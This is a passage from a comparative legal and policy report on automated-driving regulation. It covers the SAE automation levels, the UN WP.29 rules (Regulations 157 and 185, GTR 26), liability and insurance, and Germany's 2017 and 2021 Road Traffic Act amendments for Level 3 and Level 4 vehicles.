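# How Germany, Japan, South Korea and China regulate automated driving, and what the comparison says about common rules for AI

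## Automation levels and the legal questions they raise

In automated driving, a technical system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, whether the vehicle is empty or carries people who are doing something else. Between 2017 and 2026, Germany, Japan, South Korea and China each wrote rules on how such a vehicle gets onto a public road, who insures it, and who is responsible when it breaks a traffic law or injures someone. Over the same years, a United Nations body in Geneva, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), wrote technical requirements with input from all four countries. Governments have rarely regulated the same kind of artificial intelligence at the same time, partly together and partly alone, so these rules are a reasonable place to look for evidence about common rules for more general AI systems.

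Motor vehicle law developed around human drivers. One set of rules covers the vehicle, including its brakes, lights and tyres, and another covers how a person drives it. An automated driving system is part of the vehicle and also drives it, so both sets of rules apply, and most of the legal difficulty starts with this overlap.

### The six levels

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014 and prepared the current version with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The document divides driving into steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and reacting to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It doesn't count choosing the destination or the time of travel as part of driving. It also defines the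 fallback, which is what has to happen when the system fails or reaches its limits. Those limits are the operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the maker designed the system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | Human | Car with emergency braking only |
| 1, driver assistance | Human and system | Human | Human | Adaptive cruise control |
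| 2, partial automation | System | Human | Human | General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, on request | Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5, full automation | System, on any road a human could manage | System | System | None on the market |

SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1. Here, the term covers everything up to Level 2, and "automated driving" starts at Level 3.

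Super Cruise is a Level 2 system, although it looks more advanced because the driver can take both hands off the wheel. It can miss things without warning, so a camera tracks the driver's face and the system switches off if the driver looks away too long. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for the levels, says in *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021) that a person using it is still driving, because another car may cut in or something may fall off the truck ahead.

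Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot is a Level 3 system that drives the car in congested expressway traffic. Japan's transport ministry approved it for the Honda Legend in November 2020 (Honda, 2020). The first batch was 100 leased cars with a retail price of 11 million yen, or about $102,000 (Claims Journal, 2021). While the system is driving, the person behind the wheel may watch a film or use a phone (Claims Journal, 2021), but must respond to a takeover request, which is an alert to resume driving. Japanese safety standards require the system to give this alert before its operating conditions end, keep driving safely until the person takes over, and stop the car safely if they do not.

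A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried passengers in driverless taxis within limited areas since 2020. If something breaks, a Level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe stop by itself. SAE gives the example of a city-centre vehicle that switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. Some Level 3 systems can sometimes do this too, but Level 4 requires a safe stop in every case. Wendling used the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder to explain that a system that can pull over only where there is room is still Level 3.

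Remote staff make the levels slightly harder to apply. Suppose a parked van blocks a driverless vehicle's lane, and the only way past is across a double yellow line. If someone in the control centre steers the vehicle round the van with a joystick, that person is driving, and the vehicle counts as Level 3. If the same person sends an instruction and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre, it counts as Level 4. Countries that regulate driverless fleets have to decide what to require of this remote supervisor.

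### Why Level 3 is the legal break

Wendling spoke of "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5, and rejected labels such as "Level 2-Plus". If a Level 2 car fails to brake for a stationary lorry, the driver has failed in a duty to watch the road, whatever the software did. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to look away. A court can still blame the driver for something else, such as ignoring a takeover request or switching the system on where it should have stayed off, but if the driver did neither, there is no bad driving to blame on a person. The International Transport Forum's *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015) had already described this threshold as a technical and conceptual leap, and noted that several US states had drawn their legal line at the same place.

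The legal line between Level 2 and Level 3 doesn't depend on how much a system can do, as two Mercedes-Benz systems show. Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that required new law, won German approval in late 2021, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h. Its last version reached 95 km/h, according to Matta's *BYD gegen Mercedes*. It was also limited to congested motorways, daylight, good weather and stretches with high-precision maps, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Its successor in the new S-Class can do more, handling lane changes, junctions and traffic lights from the start of a trip to its end. But it needed no new law because it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

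Buyers seem to have little interest in Level 3. Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot, which cost 5,000 to 9,000 euros as an option in Germany. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW left Level 3 out of the facelifted 7 Series because demand was low, though development continues. Reports of what Mercedes will do next conflict. According to 凤凰网, the Mercedes technology chief plans to skip Level 3 and build Level 4 cars after 2030, while WardsAuto describes work on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). In China, BYD is testing Level 3 at up to 120 km/h under a licence that covers only tests. With few Level 3 cars on the road, there are few crashes and few judgments, so the comparison has to rest mostly on what the rules provide, and only a little on how courts have applied them.

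A legislature can't simply copy the SAE table. SAE itself calls the levels "technical rather than legal". A level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so one car may be at Level 3 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next street. The level also depends on the role the manufacturer intended for the human, so a driver who ignores the road while using cruise control still counts as the driver. Nobody can determine that intended role from the vehicle's behaviour. If the level determines who is responsible and the manufacturer chooses the level, someone else has to check that choice.

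### Getting permission

A new vehicle needs up to four permissions before it can serve paying customers. The first is approval of the model, which confirms that the design meets the safety requirements. The second is registration, which links an individual vehicle to a named owner or keeper, number plates and proof of insurance. Ordinary cars need only these two. The same is usually true of a private car with a Level 3 feature, because the model approval already covers the feature's operating conditions.

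Driverless fleets may need two more permissions, one to operate in a particular area or on a particular route and one to carry passengers for money. The first may be needed because a system that works in a business park may not work in the old town next to it. In 2015 the International Transport Forum foresaw licences that would match a class of vehicle to a context, such as roads other than motorways at no more than 40 km/h. Permission to carry paying passengers usually comes from the authorities that license taxis and buses. Four different offices, national and local, can be responsible for the four decisions, and a refusal from any of them prevents the service from operating.

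Countries regulate the sale of vehicle models in one of two ways. Under type approval, an authority must examine and approve a model before anyone may sell it. Japan uses this system. It amended its vehicle law with effect from April 2020 to add Level 3 equipment to the items subject to safety standards, and the ministry then granted Honda a "type designation" for the Legend. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the standards and can then sell it, while the authority tests cars afterwards and can order recalls. The United States is the best-known example, and South Korea also uses self-certification.

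Under type approval, a manufacturer must wait until an official is satisfied, which is slow when the technology is new and the official has no settled test for it. Self-certification is quicker, but manufacturers need a written standard to certify against, so a country that uses it has as much reason as any other to write detailed rules for automated driving early.

### Who answers for a crash

The law has four main ways to respond when a vehicle hurts someone, and a single crash can set off several of them.

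**Fault of the driver.** A person who drove carelessly pays for the harm. This is the oldest rule and the one Level 3 undermines.

The keeper is the person or firm that has the vehicle at its disposal. Where the law provides for keeper liability, the keeper is liable for harm from the vehicle's operation regardless of fault, whether a human or a computer was driving. The reasoning is that whoever benefits from a dangerous machine should bear its risks. The keeper of a private car is typically a household that knows nothing about the software, while the keeper of a robotaxi is normally the service operator, a company with maintenance logs and a legal department.

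**Product liability.** A producer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, generally without proof of carelessness. The victim still has to prove the defect and the causal link, which is hard with driving software. *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* (2026) reports that most Chinese product liability claims over assisted driving have failed, and that drivers could not obtain the decisive data. It adds that defendants often withhold complete records even after a court orders disclosure, citing security or confidentiality. It may also be unclear whom to sue. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the ride-hailing company, the technology supplier and the car manufacturer all faced claims.

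Fines and criminal charges punish an offender but do not compensate the victim. They assume that someone did wrong. A legislature therefore has to decide which person or company to fine when a driverless car runs a red light, or accept that nobody will be fined.

The 2026 study groups countries by who pays, and puts Germany, Japan and South Korea together under "manufacturer or operator" for Level 3 and above. This oversimplifies the law, because a keeper remains liable even when a manufacturer might also be, and the victim usually claims against the keeper's side first.

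Compulsory insurance separates compensating the victim from deciding who finally bears the loss. For example, an ordinary car with no automation runs into the back of a van at a red light. Repairs to the van cost 6,000 euros, and its driver's lost wages and medical bills come to 14,000 euros. The van driver claims the 20,000 euros from the car's insurer, which pays without waiting for anyone to find out exactly what went wrong. If the car's driver was simply inattentive, the insurer bears the loss and probably raises the premium. The police may also fine the driver, and the insurance won't cover the fine. If a defective brake hose caused the crash, the insurer can take over the van driver's claim and demand the 20,000 euros from the manufacturer, which is called recourse.

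If a Level 3 system is driving the car and the law keeps the keeper or the insurer liable, the van driver's position hardly changes, and he is paid about as quickly as before. It becomes harder for the insurer to recover the money from the manufacturer. The insurer must show that the system was driving, that no takeover request had gone unanswered, and that the software was defective. The driving data recorder helps with the first two. In Japan it must log when the equipment went on and off, when it issued a handover warning and when the driver became unable to take over, and keep the entries for six months or 2,500 events. These entries do not explain why the system failed to detect the van, and the manufacturer holds the evidence for that.

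In 2015 the International Transport Forum expected liability to move gradually from drivers to manufacturers as automation increased. That shift depends largely on recourse, the process by which insurers recover payouts from manufacturers. If insurers find recourse too costly to pursue, vehicle keepers will continue to pay through their premiums, even if the law makes manufacturers liable.

### What to compare, and how far four countries can take it

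The four countries can agree on one thing and differ on another, so the comparison keeps four layers apart:

- vocabulary: how the law defines the levels, the driver and the operating conditions;
- technical safety requirements: what the system must be able to do, and what its maker must prove;
- permission procedure: who approves what, in which order, and before or after sale;
- responsibility with insurance: who pays the victim, who can recover from whom, and who faces penalties.

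National rules converge on a layer if they have come to treat the same vehicle or crash in the same way, and diverge if they treat it differently, even where the statutes use identical words. Some differences, such as South Korea's self-certification, are older than automated driving. They still count as divergence, but they are weaker evidence that governments disagreed about automation itself.

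Germany, Japan, South Korea and China are useful to compare because each has a large car industry, and therefore has officials and engineers who know the subject and companies with money at stake. They also regulated early, Germany with a statute in 2017. Their approval traditions differ. Germany and Japan use type approval, South Korea uses self-certification, and China uses a state admission procedure built on its own national standards. If their rules are nonetheless similar, the similarity must have some cause other than shared habit.

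Four countries are a very small sample, and they differ in legal tradition, political system and market size all at once, so a difference in their rules rarely has only one possible cause. All four build cars for export, which gives them a motive for common technical rules that a country without carmakers may lack. All four also chose to legislate, so comparing them can't show what would have happened if a country had left automated driving to its existing law.

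## The United Nations rules all four helped to write

WP.29 has written rules for headlamps, brakes, tyres and seat belts since the 1950s. The forum issues them under two treaties that place different duties on a country, and it used both for automated driving.

### The two vehicle agreements

The 1958 Agreement allows a manufacturer to use one approval in many countries. Its parties write UN Regulations, each on a single subject, and each party chooses which to apply. A party that applies a Regulation must accept the type approvals that other parties grant under it. Approved parts carry a mark with the number of the approving country (E1 for Germany, E43 for Japan, E51 for South Korea), so a headlamp with an E1 mark needs no further test before it goes on sale in Japan. UN Regulations have replaced more than 50 of the EU's own directives, according to the European Commission's *Proposal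 for a Council Decision* (2026).

That arrangement doesn't suit the United States, because self-certification produces no approvals for other countries to recognise. The 1998 Agreement lets such countries take part by adopting global technical regulations, which contain requirements and test procedures but no approvals. These regulations bind manufacturers only once a country writes them into national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each party should start its national procedure for adopting all or part of the text. A party that concludes it can't do so must explain why to WP.29 in writing.

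The voting rules also differ. A new UN Regulation needs the support of four-fifths of the parties present and voting, whereas a global technical regulation needs consensus, so one vote against can block it.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement | 1949 road traffic convention | 1968 road traffic convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed, never ratified |
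| China (mainland) | No | Yes | No | No |

South Korea belongs to the 1958 Agreement, although its own vehicle law relies on self-certification. China does not belong to it. A Chinese carmaker can still apply to a German or Dutch authority for a UN approval and use it to sell across the member countries, but China does not recognise German approvals.

### The conventions that require a driver

The last two columns of the table cover two separate treaties on how people drive, the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968. They exist mainly to let motorists drive in each other's countries under similar rules. Article 8 of each requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The drafters did not intend to restrict software, but the wording seems to do so.

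The parties to the 1968 convention have amended it twice to deal with the problem. The first amendment, in force since March 2016, treats a system that influences the driving as compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the UN vehicle rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. That was enough for driver assistance, and arguably for a Level 3 system with a person behind the wheel, but not for a vehicle with nobody in it.

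The second amendment added Article 34 bis, which took effect in July 2022. Under it, a vehicle counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on operating such vehicles. The article applies only inside the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so it does not give a driverless shuttle that is legal in Germany the right to cross into Austria.

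The 1949 convention has no matching article, so Japan and South Korea have to interpret the old wording as allowing their national laws. Mainland China belongs to neither convention, so it had no treaty obstacle to remove.

### UN Regulation No. 157: one lane, at low speed

In June 2020 WP.29 adopted its first rule for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 157. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and control its distance from the car in front. Germany and Japan led the group that drafted it. The adopted text allowed the systems only at speeds up to 60 km/h and on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so in practice they could be used only in motorway congestion.

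The system must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. When it nears the limits of its operating conditions, it issues a takeover request. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. The warning must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning its fallback manoeuvre. It then switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

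At 60 km/h, a car that held its speed for those ten seconds would travel about 167 metres and need another 35 to stop. At 130 km/h, it would need about 520 metres in total. The system must be able to drive safely over that whole distance without help, which is a large part of why the drafters started with traffic jams.

Regulation No. 157 also contains numerical tests of collision avoidance. The most detailed deals with another car cutting in from the next lane. The system must avoid a crash if the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, is greater than

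v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. The first term reflects braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allow for delay before the brakes take full effect. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 24 km/h moves in front of it. The closing speed is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, so the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other car enters at 15 metres, and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, a collision is a failure. If it enters at 8 metres, a collision doesn't by itself breach the rule, since physics may have left no way out.

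The driving data recorder has to log much the same events as the Japanese rules described above require, plus the start of any emergency or fallback manoeuvre. The storage limits are the same.

The regulation took effect in January 2021, about two months after Japan approved the Honda Legend under its own standards. WP.29 extended it to lorries and buses. In June 2022 it also raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes, both from January 2023. Mercedes used the original version for its first Drive Pilot approval in Germany and needed the higher speed limit for the later 95 km/h version. In September 2026, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) adopted amendments on safety management and on using the system in more than one territory, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

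### How the 2026 texts came about

Extending Regulation No. 157 feature by feature would have taken a very long time to cover robotaxis in city centres. WP.29 had started a more general programme in 2015, and in 2019 it issued a framework document that covered Level 3 and above and split the work between two groups. One dealt with what an automated driving system must be able to do, and the other with how to check that it can. The groups later merged into a single informal working group. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, puts the whole effort at roughly ten years. NHTSA counts five years of work on the draft regulations.

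The merged group had six co-chairs, from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the two years before the vote, it held eleven hybrid and twenty-four online meetings, according to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Carmakers were involved from the start, and the group's four secretaries came from an American car industry council, a Japanese vehicle standards body, the international manufacturers' association OICA and SAE International.

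China and Japan were co-chairs. Germany took part through the Commission and through Richard Damm, the German official who chairs GRVA. South Korea voted for the result but was not among the leaders.

GRVA approved the drafts in January 2026 with some unfinished wording still in square brackets. At the next meeting, in May, the experts found that the working group had left out content agreed earlier, and they corrected the text themselves. They also considered a proposal from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, to count animals as "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question.

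WP.29 held two votes on 24 June 2026. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on UN Regulation No. 185, and all that voted supported it, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The parties to the 1998 Agreement established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 by consensus. The session report lists twelve parties in favour, including China, Japan, South Korea and the EU, which votes on behalf of Germany. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

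### What the 2026 texts require

The two texts are meant to have the same technical requirements. Both cover passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes, and Regulation No. 185 also lists two classes of light four-wheeler. Neither covers driver assistance. They set no speed limit and do not list permitted roads, because the manufacturer defines the operating conditions and must then show that the system is safe within them.

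According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the texts distinguish features that rely on a person to take over, called the "fallback user" (roughly Level 3), from those that do not (Level 4). Before handing control to the fallback user, a feature must verify that the user is ready. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, called a "mitigated risk condition".

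**Safety level.** The system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is higher than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The texts do not define it numerically.

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of processes for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, controlling software changes and learning from incidents. The system must cover the whole life of the product and pass an audit. Here the authority assesses the company, because a car that performs well today may perform badly after a careless developer updates its software.

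Each feature also needs its own safety case. For example, the maker of a robotaxi whose operating conditions include residential streets at 30 km/h might claim that the vehicle can avoid a child who steps out between parked cars whenever a careful driver could. The maker would have to define "could" in terms of distance and reaction time, list the versions of the event it considered, show results for each, and explain why those versions are a fair sample of what happens on real streets. A gap in any of these steps weakens the claim, even if the vehicle passed every test.

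The evidence comes from three kinds of testing. Virtual testing runs the software in simulation, where engineers can repeat a rare event thousands of times with slightly different speeds and angles. The simulated child, rain or radar reflection may not resemble a real one, so the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible. Track testing checks fewer events, using a physical vehicle and dummies. Tests on public roads expose the system to situations nobody thought to simulate, but dangerous events are rare there.

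Manufacturers have to monitor how their vehicles perform after sale and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation that commented on the draft, describes three layers of reporting: timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Vehicles also need a driving data recorder.

The method has changed since Regulation No. 157. The Japanese co-chair told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

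Many older vehicle rules also needed changes because they assumed a driver's seat, a steering wheel and somebody to see a warning light. Expert groups proposed 92 amendments to 88 Regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). WP.29 adopted them at the same session. Without these amendments, a vehicle with no manual controls could satisfy Regulation No. 185 but fail an unrelated requirement about brake pedals.

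### When and where they bind

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The Regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object, and that is unlikely after a unanimous vote. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was expected within about a month, which doesn't fit the six-month objection period.) Until the Regulation takes effect, no authority can grant an approval under it. A party can accept the Regulation but decline to apply it.

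Global Technical Regulation No. 26 entered the global registry on the day of the vote, but it binds no manufacturer by itself. The American response suggests that this route may be slow. The United States co-chaired the drafting and voted in favour. Five weeks later NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which covers safety cases and safety management among other topics. It will accept comments until July 2027. China has moved further. Its representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions to fit the national system.

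Manufacturers gain mutual recognition from Regulation No. 185, so one approval of an automated driving system should be valid in every country that applies the Regulation. The approval doesn't give the vehicle permission to operate. The system must comply with the traffic rules of the place where it drives, and Article 34 bis leaves the law on operation to each country. A service operator with a German approval would therefore still have to satisfy Japanese law before carrying passengers in Tokyo.

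### Can different authorities apply the same test?

Two authorities can read the phrase "competent and careful" differently. Consumer Reports accepts the comparison with a human driver as a starting point but considers it insufficient without objective criteria that a manufacturer can certify against and a regulator can check. It is also concerned that if nobody independent examines the safety case, the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. Consumer Reports was writing about American self-certification, but the same concern applies to any self-certifying country that adopts the global technical regulation, including South Korea.

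Type approval removes the second concern, since an authority must examine the safety case, but it makes the first more serious. One authority might accept a safety case that rests mostly on simulation, while another might insist on a year of supervised driving in local traffic. The text allows both. Under the 1998 Agreement, each country would apply its own view to its own market. Under the 1958 Agreement, the manufacturer can go to the first authority, and the second must recognise the approval. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the Regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to authorities that only receive an approval. Britain answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

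Under the 1958 Agreement, a country that doubts an approved vehicle can notify the approving authority that the vehicle doesn't conform, and can halt sales until the fault is corrected. This works well for a headlamp that is too dim. It is much harder to use against a safety case, because the objecting country would have no numerical limit to cite and would have to show that another authority's judgment was wrong.

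The main reply is that a complete set of numbers is impossible. The cut-in formula in Regulation No. 157 covers one situation on one type of road. City driving involves an open-ended range of situations, and a manufacturer that knows the list of tests can tune its system to pass them. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated vehicle safety quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), considers it a strength that the rules don't prescribe technology, and he expects the common requirements to reduce fragmentation. Damm told the AFP news agency that the forum had not weakened safety to bring the large markets on board.

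The reply is convincing about why the texts can't consist of pass/fail tests alone. It doesn't show that two authorities will reach the same verdict, a problem WP.29 is trying to address in other ways. One is a guidance and interpretation document, which explains the requirements and gives examples of evidence without adding obligations. GRVA considered it in September 2026 and sent it to WP.29 for the November session. On the disputed benchmark, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises wording under which manufacturers must explain how they determine and apply it, taking account of national differences. They may use several approaches, and none is presumed better than another. The authority can then see the manufacturer's reasoning, but the wording also confirms that the forum has not agreed on a single measure.

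The other means is a series of workshops where authorities and manufacturers compare how they apply the rules. WP.29 took the idea from its regulation on vehicle cyber security, which also requires an assessment of a company's processes. The first workshop took place in October 2026, with co-chairs from Canada, France and Japan.

A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found a more basic problem in Regulation No. 185. Some of its requirements have no provision on how to assess them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Authorities that meet these gaps will have to improvise, each in its own way. Better drafting can fix the gaps, but not the disagreement over the human benchmark.

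### The second phase

The June session extended the working group's mandate by three years. In November 2026 Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States requested formal authority to amend both texts. They expect at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GRVA had already adopted terms of reference for this phase in September, and the working group had planned its first meeting for December in The Hague.

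Several of the proposals concern how the user takes over from the system. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with a European road safety organisation, want the system to give up control gradually as the user takes over, and to take it back if the vehicle becomes unsafe. They also want films and games on the car's own screens to stop when the handover begins. The adopted text doesn't clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, which could matter a lot in court if a crash happens around that time.

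Japan has raised the question of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. These systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps. But engineers struggle to reproduce a particular decision or find the root cause of an accident, so it is harder to argue in a safety case that a fault won't recur. Japan has proposed only to identify the issues and then consider specific requirements.

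The European Commission has presented research on simple warning signs, such as following too closely, that could make monitoring less dependent on waiting for crashes. The research tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The data come from human drivers in an American study, so the result may not apply to software that keeps its distance reliably and makes other kinds of mistakes.

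### What the rules leave out

Neither 2026 text determines who pays after a crash, what insurance a vehicle needs, or who receives the fine when it runs a red light. This is because the treaties deal with wheeled vehicles, equipment and parts, and WP.29 has no mandate over civil liability or criminal law. AUTOCRYPT describes the global technical regulation as allocating responsibility to the automated driving system, but this means only that the system must perform the driving task, since a system can't own property or pay damages.

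The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, calls on regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear and argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. National legislatures have to decide whether to follow that advice.

The forum has left open some technical questions that will affect those decisions. The United Kingdom has proposed separating four kinds of remote support, from observing a fleet to driving a vehicle from a distance, because the adopted texts don't define them consistently. A country that wants to penalise a negligent remote supervisor must for now write its own definition. British officials have also examined whether a software supplier could get approval for the driving system separately from the car. The difficulties they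 listed included unclear legal responsibility and companies withholding information from each other.

The driving data recorder is the part of the UN rules closest to liability law. Regulation No. 157 leaves access to the recorder's data to national and regional law. An insurer that wants to recover its payout from the manufacturer therefore needs one national rule that gives it the data and another that gives it a claim.

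## Germany: the 2017 and 2021 amendments to the Road Traffic Act

Germany regulates automated driving through the Road Traffic Act, a statute from 1909 (Gesetze im Internet, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 2003). Parliament added sections 1a to 1c and 63a in 2017 for Level 3, and sections 1d to 1l in 2021 for Level 4. A 2022 ordinance sets out the Level 4 procedure in detail (Gesetze im Internet, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, 2022). Germany and France were the first countries in Europe to legislate for Level 4, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

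The amendments added new sections to the existing Road Traffic Act, so the Act's rules on registration and liability still apply to automated vehicles unless the new sections replace them. The rule for who must compensate a victim is therefore mostly the same as for ordinary cars.

### Level 3: whoever switches the system on is the driver

Sections 1a and 1b took effect on 21 June 2017. Before then, Level 3 driving had been unlawful or at least legally doubtful, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages noted in 2018. Under section 1a, a person who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the car counts as the driver, even while the system steers. That person needs a licence, must be fit to drive, and faces the same presumption of fault after a crash as any other driver.

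Section 1b allows a driver using an automated system to turn away from the traffic and the controls. Drivers must stay alert enough to take over at any time, so they may answer emails but not sleep. They must take over without delay if the system prompts them to, or if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

The Act requires drivers to notice obvious circumstances but doesn't say how much someone who is lawfully looking at a screen has to notice. Suppose a driver is watching a film on the motorway when heavy snow starts to fall, and a system designed for good weather issues no takeover request. If the car then hits another vehicle, the driver's defence depends on whether the snow was obvious to someone watching a film, which a court would have to decide. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages,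 Steininger, in a 2022 study for the research network innocam.NRW, counted the driver's remaining liability among the reasons why Level 3 cars had not reached the market by then.

The Act also sets conditions for the car. The system must be able to obey traffic rules, recognise when the driver has to take over, and warn them early enough. The driver must be able to override it at any moment. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets these conditions. The system must also comply with international rules that apply in Germany or hold a special EU approval. No such international rules existed in June 2017, when the German law took effect. The first, UN Regulation No. 157, took effect in January 2021.

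Section 63a requires the car to store its position and the time as evidence whenever control passes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover, or the system malfunctions. The entries are kept for six months, or three years if the car was in a crash.

Until 2026 the Act called these functions "highly or fully automated", which was confusing because EU law uses "fully automated" for Level 4. The Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) shortened the phrase to "automated" because, according to the bill, the old terms no longer matched international standards.

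### Drive Pilot from approval to withdrawal

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first system approved under UN Regulation No. 157. In December 2024 Mercedes announced that the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, had raised the system's speed limit from 60 to 95 km/h. At that speed the car still had to follow another vehicle in the right-hand lane of a motorway, where traffic moves at the speed of the lorries. BMW's similar system, Personal Pilot L3, became available in the 7 Series in 2024 for about 6,000 euros extra and remained limited to 60 km/h.

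Nobody outside the two companies knows how many cars have either system. The KBA's registration figures show a car's model but not its optional equipment, and the Federal Statistical Office has no figures either.

Mercedes no longer offers Drive Pilot in the S-Class, although Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* describes the system as temporarily scrapped. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes is testing an S-Class robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. BMW attributed its own withdrawal partly to the cost of the sensors and computers and to the limited situations in which drivers could use the system.

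The permission procedure can't explain these withdrawals, because a Level 3 car needs only type approval and registration, and both companies had their approvals. The UN rules had also allowed speeds up to 130 km/h since January 2023. The law may still have made the product less attractive. A buyer paid for the right to look away from the road, but had to notice problems and remained liable as the driver and usually as the keeper.

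### Level 4: a vehicle with a supervisor and no driver

A Level 4 vehicle has no driver, so the 2021 amendment divides the driver's tasks among the vehicle, its keeper, its manufacturer and the technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht). The supervisor must be a natural person who can remotely switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle may drive itself only in a defined operating area, a set of public roads that an authority has approved.

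If a parked van blocks the lane, an autonomous vehicle may not cross a solid line to pass it on its own initiative, because that would break a traffic rule. It must stop in the safest place it can and switch on its hazard lights, which the Act calls the minimal-risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and it won't endanger traffic. Once the manoeuvre is approved, the vehicle drives round the van itself. It must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor orders it.

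The supervisor also has to contact the passengers immediately. Before ending the stop, the supervisor must investigate why the vehicle stopped and document the result. These steps make sense after a sensor failure, but they are a lot of work when the vehicle has only stopped for a parked van, which happens often in cities.

The vehicles don't need constant supervision, so one person can look after several. If the radio link fails, a vehicle must reach the minimal-risk condition by itself, and passengers can trigger the same stop. A separate 2025 ordinance covers people who steer vehicles remotely rather than supervise them.

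The Act also requires the system to give human life priority over property and animals when a crash is unavoidable. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age.

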